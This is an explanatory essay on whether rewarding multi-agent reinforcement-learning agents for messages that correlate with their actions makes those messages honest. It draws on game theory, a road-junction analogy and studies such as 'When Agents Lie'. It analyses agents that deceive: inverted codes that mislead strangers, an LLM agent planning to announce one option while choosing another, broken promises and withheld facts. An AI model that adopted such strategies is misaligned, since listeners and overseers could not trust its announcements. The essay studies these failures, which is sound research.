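# Rewarding agents when their messages match their actions, and whether this makes the messages honest

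## What the reward pays for, and what counts as an honest message

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several artificial agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers often give these agents a channel for sending messages, and some add a correlation reward, which is extra reward for sending messages that are statistically related to the agent's later actions. An agent trained this way learns to send messages that fit what it does next. Such messages can look honest without being so, because "honest" covers at least three properties of a message, and an agent can earn the reward while its messages lack one or two of them.

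### Agents that send a message and then act

Each agent has a policy, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into a probability for each thing it could do next. After each attempt, the agent receives a number, the reward, and a training algorithm uses it to adjust the policy. A common algorithm is REINFORCE, which raises the weight of choices that brought a positive reward and lowers the weight of the others (Lazaridou and Baroni, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, 2020).

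*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) uses a very simple setting in which such agents can both talk and act. Two agents see a table of payoffs. One, drawn at random, sends a symbol. The other sees it and can send a symbol back. Then both act simultaneously and receive the payoffs the table lists for that pair of actions. The symbols themselves don't affect the payoffs, and each agent uses its one reward for the round to adjust its choice of both symbol and action. The two agents have different payoffs, so their interests partly agree and partly conflict, which makes this a mixed-motive game.

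A road junction without traffic lights has the same structure. Two drivers approach from different roads. Both want to avoid a collision, and each would rather cross first. One driver has a sign on her roof that can show "stop" or "go". She shows one of the words, then either stops or drives on. The other driver may look at the sign before he decides whether to wait. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar problem in real traffic, where a self-driving car is trying to cross several busy lanes and a second car will make room only if the first commits to moving along.

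### Why messages start out empty and need not be true

To agents that have not yet learned anything, the words on the sign are only two different marks. Lazaridou and Baroni note that the symbols in these simulations have no meaning or rules of use before play begins. Any meaning they acquire comes from the habits the agents develop, and more than one set of habits can work.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through the smallest case. A sender sees whether the world is in state A or state B, each with probability one half. A receiver cannot see the state and must choose an action to fit it, and both players earn 1 if the action fits and 0 if it does not. They earn 0.5 on average if the receiver guesses, and 1 if the sender uses a different symbol for each state and the receiver acts on it. They still earn 1 if they swap the symbols, so separate training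 runs can end with opposite codes. They can also stay at an average of 0.5, because the sender gains nothing by choosing symbols carefully when the receiver ignores them, and the receiver gains nothing by reading them when the sender chooses at random. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. It is a problem in practice too. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) reports that agents often failed to use the channel at all.

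In that example the two players want the same thing. When they do not, cheap talk creates a further difficulty. Economists use this term for messages that cost nothing, bind nobody and cannot be verified when sent, a definition Farrell (1987) gave in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*. A learning agent that uses cheap talk gets no direct signal about whether its messages are true. Garrido-Merchán points out that training can affect the speaker's messages only through the listener's behaviour. If the listener's response to a false message earns the speaker more reward than the response to a true one, training strengthens the false message.

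Suppose the driver sometimes means to stop short of the junction to let a passenger out, and would still like the road clear for when she moves off. She then wants the other driver to wait whether she is about to stop or drive on, so showing "go" helps her in both cases. Her gain from lying is how much more she earns by announcing one act and doing the other than by announcing her act truthfully. Once the other driver notices that she always shows "go", he learns nothing from the sign. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves a similar result for a model of two distrustful parties in which every type of sender wants the receiver to cooperate more. Free messages in a one-round exchange therefore carry no information in equilibrium.

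The gain from lying also depends on what everyone else does. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) treats a publicly announced action as a promise and calculates what an agent gains or loses by breaking it. In its Volunteer's Dilemma game, everyone suffers a large loss unless at least one agent accepts a smaller one. An agent that announces "volunteer" and then holds back gains if another agent volunteers, but suffers the large loss if nobody does.

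Cheap talk can still convey information. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that talk generally leads to efficient outcomes and the view that it is never credible. How much it can convey depends on how closely the sender's and receiver's interests agree. A theorem by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, which Garrido-Merchán restates, quantifies this. Suppose a sender knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants to match that number, and the sender wants the receiver to overshoot it by a fixed amount. If the overshoot is 0.05, the sender can at best tell the receiver which of three intervals contains the number. At 0.1 there are at most two intervals, and at 0.25 or more the sender can convey nothing. These limits hold no matter how many different messages the sender can choose from.

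The sender in Crawford and Sobel's model reports a fact that is already settled, though, while the driver announces a move she can still change. Farrell studied a case closer to the junction, in which firms decide whether to enter a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve at the lowest cost. Cheap talk partly coordinated the firms, but it could not fully coordinate them if their interests conflicted even slightly.

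### Two forms of correlation reward

With a correlation reward, the speaker's messages directly affect its own reward, however the listener responds. This reward comes in two forms.

Mutual information measures how much one learns about one variable by observing another. The mutual-information bonus rewards an agent according to how well its message predicts its own action, whatever anyone takes the message to mean. The driver earns it if someone with a long record of her signs and moves could tell from today's sign what she was about to do. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) uses the same mathematics for a different purpose. It measures the mutual information between a message and the receiving agent's action, which concerns the listener's response and doesn't show whether the sender does what it signaled.

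The match bonus, κ, requires a codebook, in which the designer decides beforehand that one sign means stopping and the other means driving on. The driver receives κ each time her action matches her sign. When agents invent their own symbols, somebody has to supply the meanings from outside. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one way to do this, called grounding, in which extra supervised training ties the agents' messages to an external source of meaning.

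If the driver must show a sign every time, a bonus of κ for a match gives her the same incentives as a fine of κ for a mismatch, since the two schemes differ only by a constant. If she may leave the sign blank, the incentives differ, because a blank sign forfeits the bonus but avoids the fine. Seen as a fine, the match bonus resembles the lying costs that economists study. In the main model of *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (2020), the sender suffers a psychological cost for a lie whether or not it hurts anyone. In a variant, the sender suffers this cost only when the receiver trusted the lie and was worse off for it. The match bonus is closer to the main model, since a driver whose sign doesn't match her action forfeits κ even if nobody looked at the sign. However, the lies in that work are about a state of the world rather than the sender's own next action.

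With either bonus, messages are no longer cheap talk in the strict sense, because the speaker's payoff now depends on what it announces. Under the match bonus, a driver who shows "go" loses κ if it is about to stop and nothing if it is about to drive on. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* gives a reason to expect this difference to matter. In its model, even a very small message cost makes messages partly informative again if the cost differs between types of sender.

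### Whether the reward changes the words or the deeds

A driver who signals "stop" and then drives on can remove the mismatch by changing either the message or the action. Which one changes depends partly on which part of the agent the reward trains.

Eccles and colleagues give each agent one policy for messages and another for actions, and apply their mutual-information term to the message policy. The term favours messages that depend on everything the speaker has seen, done and heard so far, so it covers the next action only as far as that action follows from this history. Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2025), in *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, link messages to the sender's actions directly. An extra network, used only during training, tries to predict the sender's action from its message, and the prediction error adjusts the part of the agent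 that writes messages. In both systems the bonus pushes messages to reflect the speaker's actions but doesn't directly change those actions. Such training would make the driver at the junction better at forecasting her own driving, but having said she would stop would give her no added reason to do so.

The result can differ if the designer adds the bonus to the ordinary reward and trains both the message and the action on the total, as Lowe and colleagues train both on their task reward. The driver who showed "stop" and drove on can then earn κ next time either by showing "go" or by stopping, and training will tend towards whichever loses her less of the ordinary reward. She will learn to show "go" if getting across first is worth a great deal to her, but she may learn to stop if it is worth little. She can learn to match her action to her message only if her action policy takes that message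 as an input, as it does in the game of Lowe and colleagues, where both agents observe every message sent in the round.

Training both choices also has a side effect under the mutual-information bonus. If a driver always drives on, her sign gives no information about what she will do, so she earns no bonus even if she always shows "go". Unlike the match bonus, the mutual-information bonus therefore gives her an incentive to stop now and then, even when stopping serves no purpose.

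### Informative, truthful and sincere

A message is informative if a listener can learn something new from it. It is truthful if, under the shared meaning, it names the act that the sender then takes. It is sincere if it names the act that the sender intended when sending it. Here, an honest signal is a message with all three properties, although biologists often use the term for any reliable signal. The table lists four habits that the driver might have, assuming that the other driver knows only her sign and her habits.

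| The driver's habit | Informative? | Truthful? | Sincere? | Mutual-information bonus | Match bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes stops, sometimes drives on, and announces each correctly and in earnest | Yes | Yes | Yes | High | Every time |
| Always drives on and always shows "go" | No | Yes | Yes | None | Every time |
| Deliberately shows "stop" before driving on and "go" before stopping | Yes, to those who know the habit | No | No | High | Never |
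| Shows "go" whatever she is about to do | No | Only when she drives on | Only when she means to drive on | None | Only when she drives on |

The driver with the reversed sign earns the same mutual-information bonus as the one who announces everything correctly. A neighbour who knows her habits can cross safely by taking the sign to mean its opposite, while a stranger who reads it as English may be hit. Calling her untruthful assumes that the English meaning is the shared one. If every driver in the town used the sign in reverse, "stop" would be their word for driving on, and her announcements would be true. Judging whether a message is truthful therefore requires a meaning that comes from something other than the correlation between message and action.

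Truthfulness and sincerity can differ when something happens between the message and the act. If the driver shows "go" and means it, but brakes because a cyclist swerves in front of her, her message was sincere but turned out untrue. If she shows "go" while planning to stop for her passenger, but then notices a lorry close behind her and drives on because braking would be dangerous, her message was insincere but turned out true, and it earns κ. Designers compute both bonuses from messages and actions alone, so neither bonus distinguishes a true message that was sincere from one that was not.

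It is not obvious what would count as an intention in an artificial agent. A simple policy network may contain nothing that corresponds to a plan. One workable substitute is the action the policy would have chosen when it sent the message, before any reply arrived. Agents built on language models can be asked for their plans more directly. *When Agents Lie* (2026) asks each agent to write a private plan, make a public announcement, and then choose its action. In one of the sample prompts, an agent plans to choose the expensive option but announce the cheap one to gain the others' trust. A researcher can compare the announcement with the plan to judge sincerity, and with the action to judge truthfulness. Because the model wrote the plan on request, the plan is evidence of an intention but may not capture all of it.

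### Signalling and listening

Lowe and colleagues define one term for the speaker's side of communication and one for the listener's. Positive signalling is a statistical dependence between an agent's messages and its own observations or actions. Positive listening is a change in an agent's behaviour caused by the messages it receives. Researchers can test for it by comparing what the agent does after receiving a message with what it does when the message is blank. Lowe and colleagues admit that both definitions are loose, and most agents that can communicate will satisfy them to some degree. Usage also varies, and the survey *Emergent Language* (2024) describes positive signalling as a relation between messages and observations, whereas a correlation reward concerns the link between messages and actions.

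Positive signalling is a weaker property than being informative. If the driver's car is already braking hard, her "stop" sign depends on her action but tells the other driver nothing new. Even an informative sign doesn't help if he is looking the other way. Lazaridou and Baroni likewise conclude that positive signalling doesn't guarantee communication between trained agents, because the receiver may be ignoring the messages.

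The reward does not depend on the listener. Garrido-Merchán discusses a different reward, which rewards a speaker for the causal effect of its messages on others. If the listener ignores messages, that effect is zero, so the speaker has no reason to prefer one message to another. Under a match bonus, the driver facing an inattentive listener still earns κ by showing the right word, and this is her best choice because the sign affects nothing else. Under a mutual-information bonus, any predictive code is equally good for her, including the reversed one. A correlation reward can therefore get a speaker out of babbling without the listener's help, but it cannot make the listener attend to the messages.

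The researchers who proposed these bonuses claimed no more than this. Eccles and colleagues write that most policies that maximise their bonus do not earn a high task reward. They offer the bonus as a way to get agents to start using the channel, so that ordinary training can then find a useful code. Their setting was fully cooperative, and Zhu and colleagues also tested their method on cooperative tasks. An agent whose partners share its goals has little reason to deceive them, so success on such tasks is weak evidence about honesty in a mixed-motive game. We therefore need evidence on which of the three properties a correlation reward produces when the speaker can gain from lying, and under what conditions.

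## What message–action correlation can and cannot detect

The mutual-information bonus can encourage honesty only if its size differs between honest and dishonest messages, which depends on the formula used to calculate it. Researchers also use this formula to measure how well agents communicate after training, and call the result speaker consistency.

### Calculating speaker consistency

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced speaker consistency as a score between 0 and 1 for how regularly an agent pairs a particular symbol with a particular action. Lowe and colleagues use a simpler version, the mutual information between an agent's message *m* and its next action *a*:

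speaker consistency = Σ p(a, m) × log₂ [ p(a, m) / ( p(a) × p(m) ) ]

Here p(a, m) is the share of episodes in which the agent sent message *m* and then took action *a*, p(a) is the share in which it took action *a*, and p(m) is the share in which it sent message *m*. The sum is over all pairs of messages and actions. If the logarithms are base 2, the result is in bits, and one bit is enough to answer a question with two equally likely answers. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same name for a different measure, the similarity between messages about the same type of event, which does not involve the speaker's actions.

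Suppose the driver at the junction stops on half her trips and drives on during the other half, and her sign matches her act 90% of the time in both cases. The fraction inside the logarithm is how often a sign and an act occur together, divided by how often they would do so by chance. She shows "stop" and stops on 45% of trips, where chance would give 25%, so the ratio is 1.8 and its logarithm is 0.85. She shows "stop" but drives on during 5% of trips, so the ratio is 0.2 and its logarithm is −2.32. The figures for "go" are the same. Weighting the logarithms by the 90% of trips that match and the 10% that don't gives a speaker consistency of 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, or about 0.53 bits.

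Now suppose that her sign matches her act only 10% of the time. On 45% of trips she shows "stop" and drives on, and on 5% she shows "stop" and stops. The formula uses the same probabilities as before, but for different pairs of sign and act, so the result is again 0.53 bits. An inverted code therefore gets the same reward as an equally consistent truthful one. If the designer rewards each trip with the logarithm for that trip, this driver gains 0.85 for each false sign and loses 2.32 for each true one.

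Between these two cases, the bonus falls to 0.19 bits when 75% of signs match and to zero at 50%, then rises to a full bit when none match. A driver who starts training with 40% of her signs matching would have to lose some of her bonus before becoming truthful, so the bonus on its own pushes her towards complete inversion. At exactly 50% it pushes her neither way, and chance or some other part of her reward determines which code she adopts.

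The formula doesn't require one sign per act either. Lowe and colleagues note that a speaker can score highly with several signs for the same act, as long as the sets of signs for different acts hardly overlap. The driver could use two signs for stopping and two others for driving on without losing any of her bonus.

### When an inverted code deceives

An inverted code's effect on a listener depends on how he reads it. Consider the driver whose signs match her actions on 10% of trips. A neighbour who has learned her habits expects the opposite of what she shows and is right 90% of the time. Someone who ignores the sign and guesses is right half the time. A stranger who relies on the ordinary meaning is right only 10% of the time, so he would be better off if she had no sign. Her speaker consistency is 0.53 bits in all three cases.

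The code is therefore harmless to the neighbour, who would be misled only if she suddenly started telling the truth, but it deceives the stranger, at least in its effect.

The ordinary reward sometimes corrects an inverted code. If the stranger trusts a false "stop" and pulls out, the collision hurts both drivers, so the speaker has a reason to abandon that half of the code. The reward does not correct the code when the listener's mistake benefits her. But a listener who learns from experience will eventually decode her signs, so she can keep deceiving people only if they cannot learn or she keeps meeting new ones.

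Each speaker in a group can also be consistent without the group sharing a code. *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities* (2026) compared the messages that artificial agents sent about objects of the same class. The sender's messages for a class closely resembled one another but correlated little or not at all with the receiver's messages for that class. Each agent had developed its own protocol, which measuring only the sender's consistency would not have revealed.

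### The same ambiguity in peer prediction

Peer prediction schemes pay people for reports that nobody can check, such as labels for training data or grades for other students' work. Each person's payment depends on how their report compares with someone else's. In *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) asked whether agents that learn from these payments end up reporting truthfully.

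In the model, two agents, Alice and Bob, each see a private signal of 0 or 1 in every round and report a 0 or a 1. An agent can report its signal truthfully, flip it, always report 1, or always report 0. Under the payment rule, known as correlated agreement, Alice gains 1 if her report matches Bob's report on the same task, and loses 1 if it matches his report on the previous task. The penalty cancels whatever the agents would gain by always giving the same answer.

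Suppose the two signals agree 80% of the time and 0 and 1 are equally common. If both agents tell the truth, each earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 per round on average. If both flip their signals, their reports agree just as often, so each still earns 0.3. If only one flips, each loses 0.3, and an agent that always gives the same report earns nothing.

Feng and colleagues therefore count learning as successful if both agents settle on the truth or both settle on flipping. They explain that no scheme can tell these two outcomes apart without outside information. Knowing which signal is more common may be enough, but it would not help in the example above, where both signals are equally common.

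Their theorem establishes that learning succeeds in this sense with probability 1, given the following conditions:

- The pairs of signals are independent from round to round and follow one fixed distribution. All four combinations can occur, and each combination in which the signals agree is more likely than either combination in which they differ.
- Each agent chooses among its four options by a fixed rule that depends only on what each option would have earned so far. The rule treats the options alike apart from their earnings and never makes a lower-earning option more likely than a higher-earning one. As one option's lead over the others grows without limit, the probability of choosing it approaches 1.
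- The agents randomise independently of each other and of the signals.
- The probability of choosing anything other than the leading option shrinks fast enough as the lead grows. Formally, it stays below a non-increasing function of the lead whose integral from 1 to infinity is finite.

Feng and colleagues added the last condition in a revision, after Sergey Alexeev found an issue with the convergence claim in the 2022 version. Without it, the proof still shows that both agents' probabilities of choosing the same option, truth or flipping, approach 1, but not that the agents eventually stop choosing anything else.

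The weaker assumption that agents learn with no-regret algorithms is not enough. In the long run, a no-regret algorithm does about as well on average as always choosing the best single option. Feng and colleagues prove that, for any payment rule based on a fixed number of recent rounds, some no-regret algorithms reach neither outcome. In their counterexample, the agents ignore their signals and follow a sequence of reports chosen in advance. Only the proof supports the positive result, because the simulations used signals that broke the theorem's correlation condition, and their measure of convergence also counted runs in which both agents settled on the same uninformative report.

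Peer prediction differs from a correlation reward in two ways. First, it gives Alice a reason to be truthful if Bob is, because she loses money by flipping her report when he tells the truth. Under a correlation reward, the driver can invert her code alone, because the formula compares her sign only with her own act. Second, nobody can check Alice's report, but anyone at the junction can see whether the driver stopped, so the designer needs only an agreed meaning for her sign to find out whether it was true.

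### Coordinating without a shared code

Successful coordination doesn't prove that agents share a code either. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play a game from separate rooms. The sender sees a red or green light and sends a signal, and the receiver then opens or closes a switch. Both earn 1 if the switch position suits the light and lose 1 if it doesn't. They aren't told which position suits which light, and the sender never sees what the receiver does. Over many rounds, each agent plays both roles.

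After 10,000 rounds, the pairs earned the maximum reward on average across 1,000 repetitions of the experiment. Kondylidis and colleagues then checked whether the sender, if given its own signal, would have made the same move as the receiver. It would have done so always or nearly always in about 40% of the repetitions, and never or hardly ever in another 40%.

For example, two agents, Anna and Ben, could use opposite codes. Anna sends X for red and Y for green, and Ben does the reverse. Each has learned to decode the other, so every round succeeds. But Anna sends X when she sees red and responds to Ben's X with the move that suits green. Neither agent receives any evidence of the difference, because they observe only the signals and the rewards.

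The arrangement fails when a third agent joins, because the newcomer has only one way of reading X and cannot decode both Anna and Ben. Average reward had been at its maximum of 1, but was only 0.80 after another 10,000 rounds. Reward recovered in the repetitions where the original pair shared a code, but not in those where they used opposite codes.

Groups that started with three freely mixing agents almost always developed a shared code, because any two senders had a common listener that could understand both only if they used the signals the same way. In 98% of rounds, the sender would have made the same move as the receiver, and the group adapted when a fourth agent joined. When two of the three agents never met during training, mismatched codes came back, and average reward fell to 0.71 once those two could interact.

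The experiment by Kondylidis and colleagues shows that agents can get perfect results and signal consistently while using opposite codes. It doesn't show that a correlation reward causes misunderstandings, because it used no such reward and the agents had identical interests. Mixing the agents solves only part of the problem, since a group that shares an inverted code would still mislead an outsider who reads its messages as English.

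### Acts that never vary and acts that vary for no reason

Speaker consistency also depends on how much the speaker's actions vary. A driver who always shows "stop" and always stops earns no bonus, because p(a, m), p(a) and p(m) all equal 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Lowe and colleagues point out that the same holds for any agent that takes the same action whatever it observes.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* writes mutual information as the entropy of the action minus the entropy of the action given the message. Entropy is the average uncertainty about something, measured in bits. The paper applies this formula to the receiving agent's action, but it also holds for the sender's. An agent can therefore raise its bonus by making its messages more predictive of its actions, or by making its actions harder to predict without the messages.

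Rewarding mutual information between messages and actions can favour a less truthful driver over a more truthful one. A driver who stops on one trip in ten and always signals correctly gets a reward of 0.47 bits. A driver who stops on half her trips and shows the wrong sign on a tenth of all her trips gets 0.53 bits.

The extreme case is a driver who tosses a coin at every junction, announces the result and obeys it. She gets a bonus of one bit, the maximum with two possible acts. Her signs are informative, truthful and sincere, so they are honest signals by the definitions used here. But half the time she stops for no reason, and her signs only remove uncertainty that she created by tossing the coin. She gets the same bonus as a driver who signals just as accurately but stops on half her trips because passengers need to get out.

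Not every system built on mutual information has this side effect. Zhu and colleagues start from a lower bound on mutual information with two terms, one for how well a network predicts the action from the message and one for the entropy of the action. They train on the prediction term alone and use it to adjust only the part of the agent that writes messages. Leaving out the entropy term makes no difference while the actions are taken as given, because changing the messages doesn't change that entropy. But if a designer used the prediction term to reward both messages and actions, the driver who always stops would earn the maximum, because her action is perfectly predictable.

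### What the listener already knows

Suppose next that the driver's brake lights always come on before she stops and at no other time, and that the other driver can see them. She stops on half her trips and always shows the right sign. Her speaker consistency is one bit, but the other driver learns nothing from the sign that he hasn't already learned from the lights.

Conditional mutual information captures this difference. It is the average of the mutual information for each thing the listener might observe, weighted by how often he observes it. When the brake lights are on, she always stops, and when they are off, she never does, so the sign has no uncertainty left to remove and the conditional mutual information is zero. If the lights were right on only 80% of trips, whichever act she chose, the sign would add about 0.72 bits.

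Similarly, Lowe and colleagues' agents sent messages that correlated with their own actions but did not influence other agents. A separate network could predict an agent's action almost as well without its message as with it, because both agents could already see the payoff table.

Speaker consistency can also be low when a speaker's messages are informative, because it ignores what the listener knows. Suppose a driver shows true signs by day and inverted signs at night, and makes as many trips by day as at night. Over all her trips, her sign matches her act half the time and her speaker consistency is zero. Yet a listener who knows her habit and can see whether it is dark can tell from her sign exactly what she will do.

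A designer could reward conditional mutual information instead, but would have to know what the listener observes. Jaques and colleagues use a related reward that compares the listener's probable actions given the message and its own observations with its probable actions given the observations alone. However, this reward measures the message's effect on the listener, not whether the speaker does what it announced.

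### What a match bonus changes

The match bonus compares the sign with a fixed codebook, which changes the payment for several of these habits.

| The driver's habit | Mutual-information bonus per trip | Average match bonus per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Stops on half her trips, 90% of signs match | 0.53 bits | 0.9κ |
| Stops on half her trips, 10% of signs match | 0.53 bits | 0.1κ |
| Stops on one trip in ten, all signs match | 0.47 bits | κ |
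| Always shows "stop" and stops | 0 | κ |
| Announces a coin toss and obeys it | 1 bit | κ |
| Stops on half her trips, all signs match, but her brake lights already show what she will do | 1 bit | κ |

An inverted code now earns less than a truthful one, and every additional true sign raises the driver's bonus, whatever strategy she starts from. She also has no reason to vary her acts, since deciding by coin flip earns no more than always stopping. *Wanting to be Understood* (2025) describes a similar pair of rewards for agents that watch each other's movements. One requires exact imitation. The other requires only high mutual information between what an agent sees and what it then does, so a consistent response of some other kind could earn as much as copying.

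The codebook helps only if the listener uses the same one. In some countries drivers flash their headlights to give way, and in others to warn that they are coming through. A designer whose codebook defines a flash as giving way will give a reward of κ for flashes that mislead anyone who has learned to read them as a warning.

The match bonus also does nothing to make messages informative. A driver who always stops earns κ on every trip for a sign that tells nobody anything, and so does a driver whose brake lights make the sign redundant. If the bonus trains a driver's actions as well as her signs, it favours actions she can choose early and carry out whatever happens. If she shows "go" and then brakes for a cyclist, she loses κ, so a large bonus could make her less willing to respond to what she sees after sending the message. If the rules let her leave the sign blank or choose a vaguer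 one, she can avoid making a clear promise.

Both bonuses also leave out everything the speaker knows apart from her own next action. Suppose the driver knows there is ice just beyond the junction, where the other driver cannot see it. She shows "stop", stops, and lets him drive onto the ice. Her sign is informative, truthful and sincere, and it earns her the match bonus, but she would earn nothing more by warning him about the ice.

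Encouraging such warnings requires a different kind of reward. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) built one for language-model agents in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*. Each agent sees part of a table of ratings, and the team must find the option with the highest total. A program calculates the probability each listener should assign to the correct option, given what that listener knows, and rewards statements that raise it. Raising it from one quarter to one half for one listener earns one bit. Repeating a rating that everyone has already seen earns nothing, which deals with the brake-light problem. The statement must also be correct and supported by what the speaker has seen or heard, so a lucky guess earns nothing and an invented rating brings a penalty.

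Chen and colleagues then tested the trained models on other tasks. In one, agents have to make a group decision using facts that they hold privately. The share of those facts that agents disclosed rose for all three models, from 68.5% to 74.3% for one and from 9.9% to 15.3% for the model that disclosed the least. However, when they checked conversations from that task and two others against a list of common failures, the rate of withholding information barely changed, from 18.5% to 18.7%. That rate combines all three tasks, so it doesn't strictly contradict the rise in disclosure, but together the two results suggest a modest improvement at best.

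The method also requires the designer to know every relevant fact, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended tasks would need some other way to value information. Their agents all wanted the team to find the right option, so the researchers did not test whether such a reward could get an agent to reveal a fact it gains by hiding.

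## When a bonus outweighs the gain from lying

A match bonus rewards a speaker for doing what she said she would do, but she may gain more by doing something else. The bonus κ needed to prevent this depends on how much she gains by lying, and she gains only if the listener believes at least part of her message. Economists have worked out how much he should believe when messages carry no direct reward or penalty, which gives a baseline for judging what the bonus adds.

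### What free talk can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a speaker whose interests partly conflict with the listener's can tell him only roughly what she knows. This result holds in equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

In the earlier example of a number between 0 and 1, the speaker wants the listener to choose a number 0.1 too high. She can say "low" for numbers below 0.3 and "high" for the rest. The listener then chooses the middle of the interval, 0.15 or 0.65. If her number is exactly 0.3, she would like him to choose 0.4, which is equally far from both, so she is indifferent between the two words. She prefers "low" for smaller numbers and "high" for larger ones, so she never gains by lying. But if the listener believed exact numbers, she would add 0.1 to every one of them. Farrell and Rabin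 explain that rough messages can be credible because the only exaggeration available is too large to be tempting.

*Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and gives a correct proof. The theorem still holds, but it does not establish whether agents that learn by trial and error will reach these equilibria.

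The babbling equilibrium also exists in any cheap-talk game. Farrell and Rabin call it absurd when the players share a language and the speaker has no reason to lie. They argue that listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Agents trained from scratch lack this starting point unless a codebook supplies it.

### Announcing an act

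A speaker who announces her own next move can still change her mind, so the listener also has to consider whether she will follow through. Farrell and Rabin use the example of Susan and Roberto, who want to eat together and can choose among several restaurants. Susan tells Roberto which one she is going to, and she wants him to believe her if and only if it is true. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-signalling. The message is also self-committing, because if Roberto believes it, Susan has a reason to do what she announced.

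Farrell and Rabin consider a message with both properties highly credible, but two such messages can still conflict. If Pat and Chris want to spend the evening together but prefer different activities, each can announce a different plan, and then neither knows where to go.

A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma has neither property. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, although both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The speaker wants the listener to cooperate whether or not she plans to, and even if he believes her promise, she has no reason to keep it.

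The game theorist Robert Aumann (1990) described a harder case. Two hunters each choose between stag and rabbits. They get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. The message "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because if the listener believes it, the speaker gets 9 by hunting stag and only 8 by hunting rabbits. But it is not self-signalling, because a speaker who has decided on rabbits still wants the other hunter to go after the stag, which gets her 8 instead of 7. She would announce "stag" whatever she planned, so Aumann concluded that the listener learns nothing from the announcement.

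Farrell and Rabin find this argument strong but suspect that talk would still help the hunters. *Valuable Cheap Talk and Equilibrium Selection* (Jamison, 2012) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which players can talk without limit before a game. Only credible announcements affect what players expect, and an announcement is credible if the announced act would be a best response to what the others seem likely to do. Players who talk as well as they can under these rules reach an efficient equilibrium. However, a message needs only to be self-committing to count as credible, so the model assumes away the problem that Aumann raised.

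Farrell suggested in 1988 that Aumann's objection is compelling if the speaker chooses her act before her message, but less clearly so if she chooses it afterwards. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this with students in Barcelona, who played three versions of the stag hunt for money. One version used Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten. When senders wrote a message and then chose an act, they announced the equivalent of "stag" in 95% of rounds, and both players chose it in 86%. Without messages, both players chose it in 13% to 21% of rounds, depending on the version. When senders had to choose their act first, behaviour was closer to Aumann's prediction.

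Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma to see whether students felt bound by what they had written. Senders promised to cooperate in 79% of rounds but kept only about one promise in ten. The messages in the stag hunt therefore seem to have worked because a sender gained by keeping a promise that the receiver believed. The effect was weaker in an experiment Charness cites by Clark and colleagues, who used a similar game in which both players sent messages. Players announced the equivalent of "stag" 81% of the time but chose it only 42%.

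### The bonus in a prisoner's dilemma

This example adds a match bonus to a prisoner's dilemma in which both players earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. One player announces an action, then both act, and the speaker gets the bonus, κ, if her action matches her announcement. The table shows her total reward with two kinds of listener. One cooperates only if he hears "cooperate", and the other always defects.

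| Announcement | Act | Listener cooperates only on hearing "cooperate" | Listener always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cooperate" | Cooperates | 3 + κ | κ |
| "Cooperate" | Defects | 5 | 1 |
| "Defect" | Defects | 1 + κ | 1 + κ |
| "Defect" | Cooperates | 0 | 0 |

With the trusting listener, the speaker earns 3 + κ by keeping her promise and 5 by breaking it, so keeping it is her best choice only if the bonus κ exceeds 2. With a smaller bonus, such as 1.9, she still does better by breaking it.

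When the listener always defects, any positive κ makes it best for the speaker to say "I will defect" and then defect. Her message is truthful and sincere. But she sends it every time, so the listener learns nothing from it, and nobody cooperates.

A self-interested listener in a single round behaves like the one who always defects, because defecting earns him more whatever the speaker does. The threshold of 2 applies only if the listener rewards promises for some other reason, perhaps because the designer programmed him to or because he cares about later rounds.

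Giving the bonus to both players does not solve this problem. Suppose both announce an act at the same time, and each gets a bonus of more than 2 for matching it. Each will then do as announced, since breaking an announcement gains at most 2, so choosing an announcement is the same as choosing an act. A player who announces "defect" earns 2 more than one who announces "cooperate" if the other player announces "cooperate", and 1 more if the other announces "defect". Both therefore announce that they will defect, and then do so.

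The threshold also depends on whether the bonus trains the agent's actions as well as its messages. If the designer trains only the messages of an agent that always defects, the agent gets 5 for a false "cooperate" and 1 + κ for a true "defect". The bonus must then exceed 4, which is twice the threshold for an agent that can also learn to cooperate.

### The bonus in Aumann's game

Suppose the listener in Aumann's game hunts stag if he hears "stag" and rabbits if he hears "rabbits". A speaker who has decided to hunt rabbits, the safe act, gets 8 by announcing "stag" and 7 + κ by announcing "rabbits". Without the bonus κ, she gains 1 by misleading him, so κ must exceed 1 to make her tell the truth. If she has not yet chosen her act, she needs no bonus to be honest, because she already gets 9 by announcing "stag" and hunting it.

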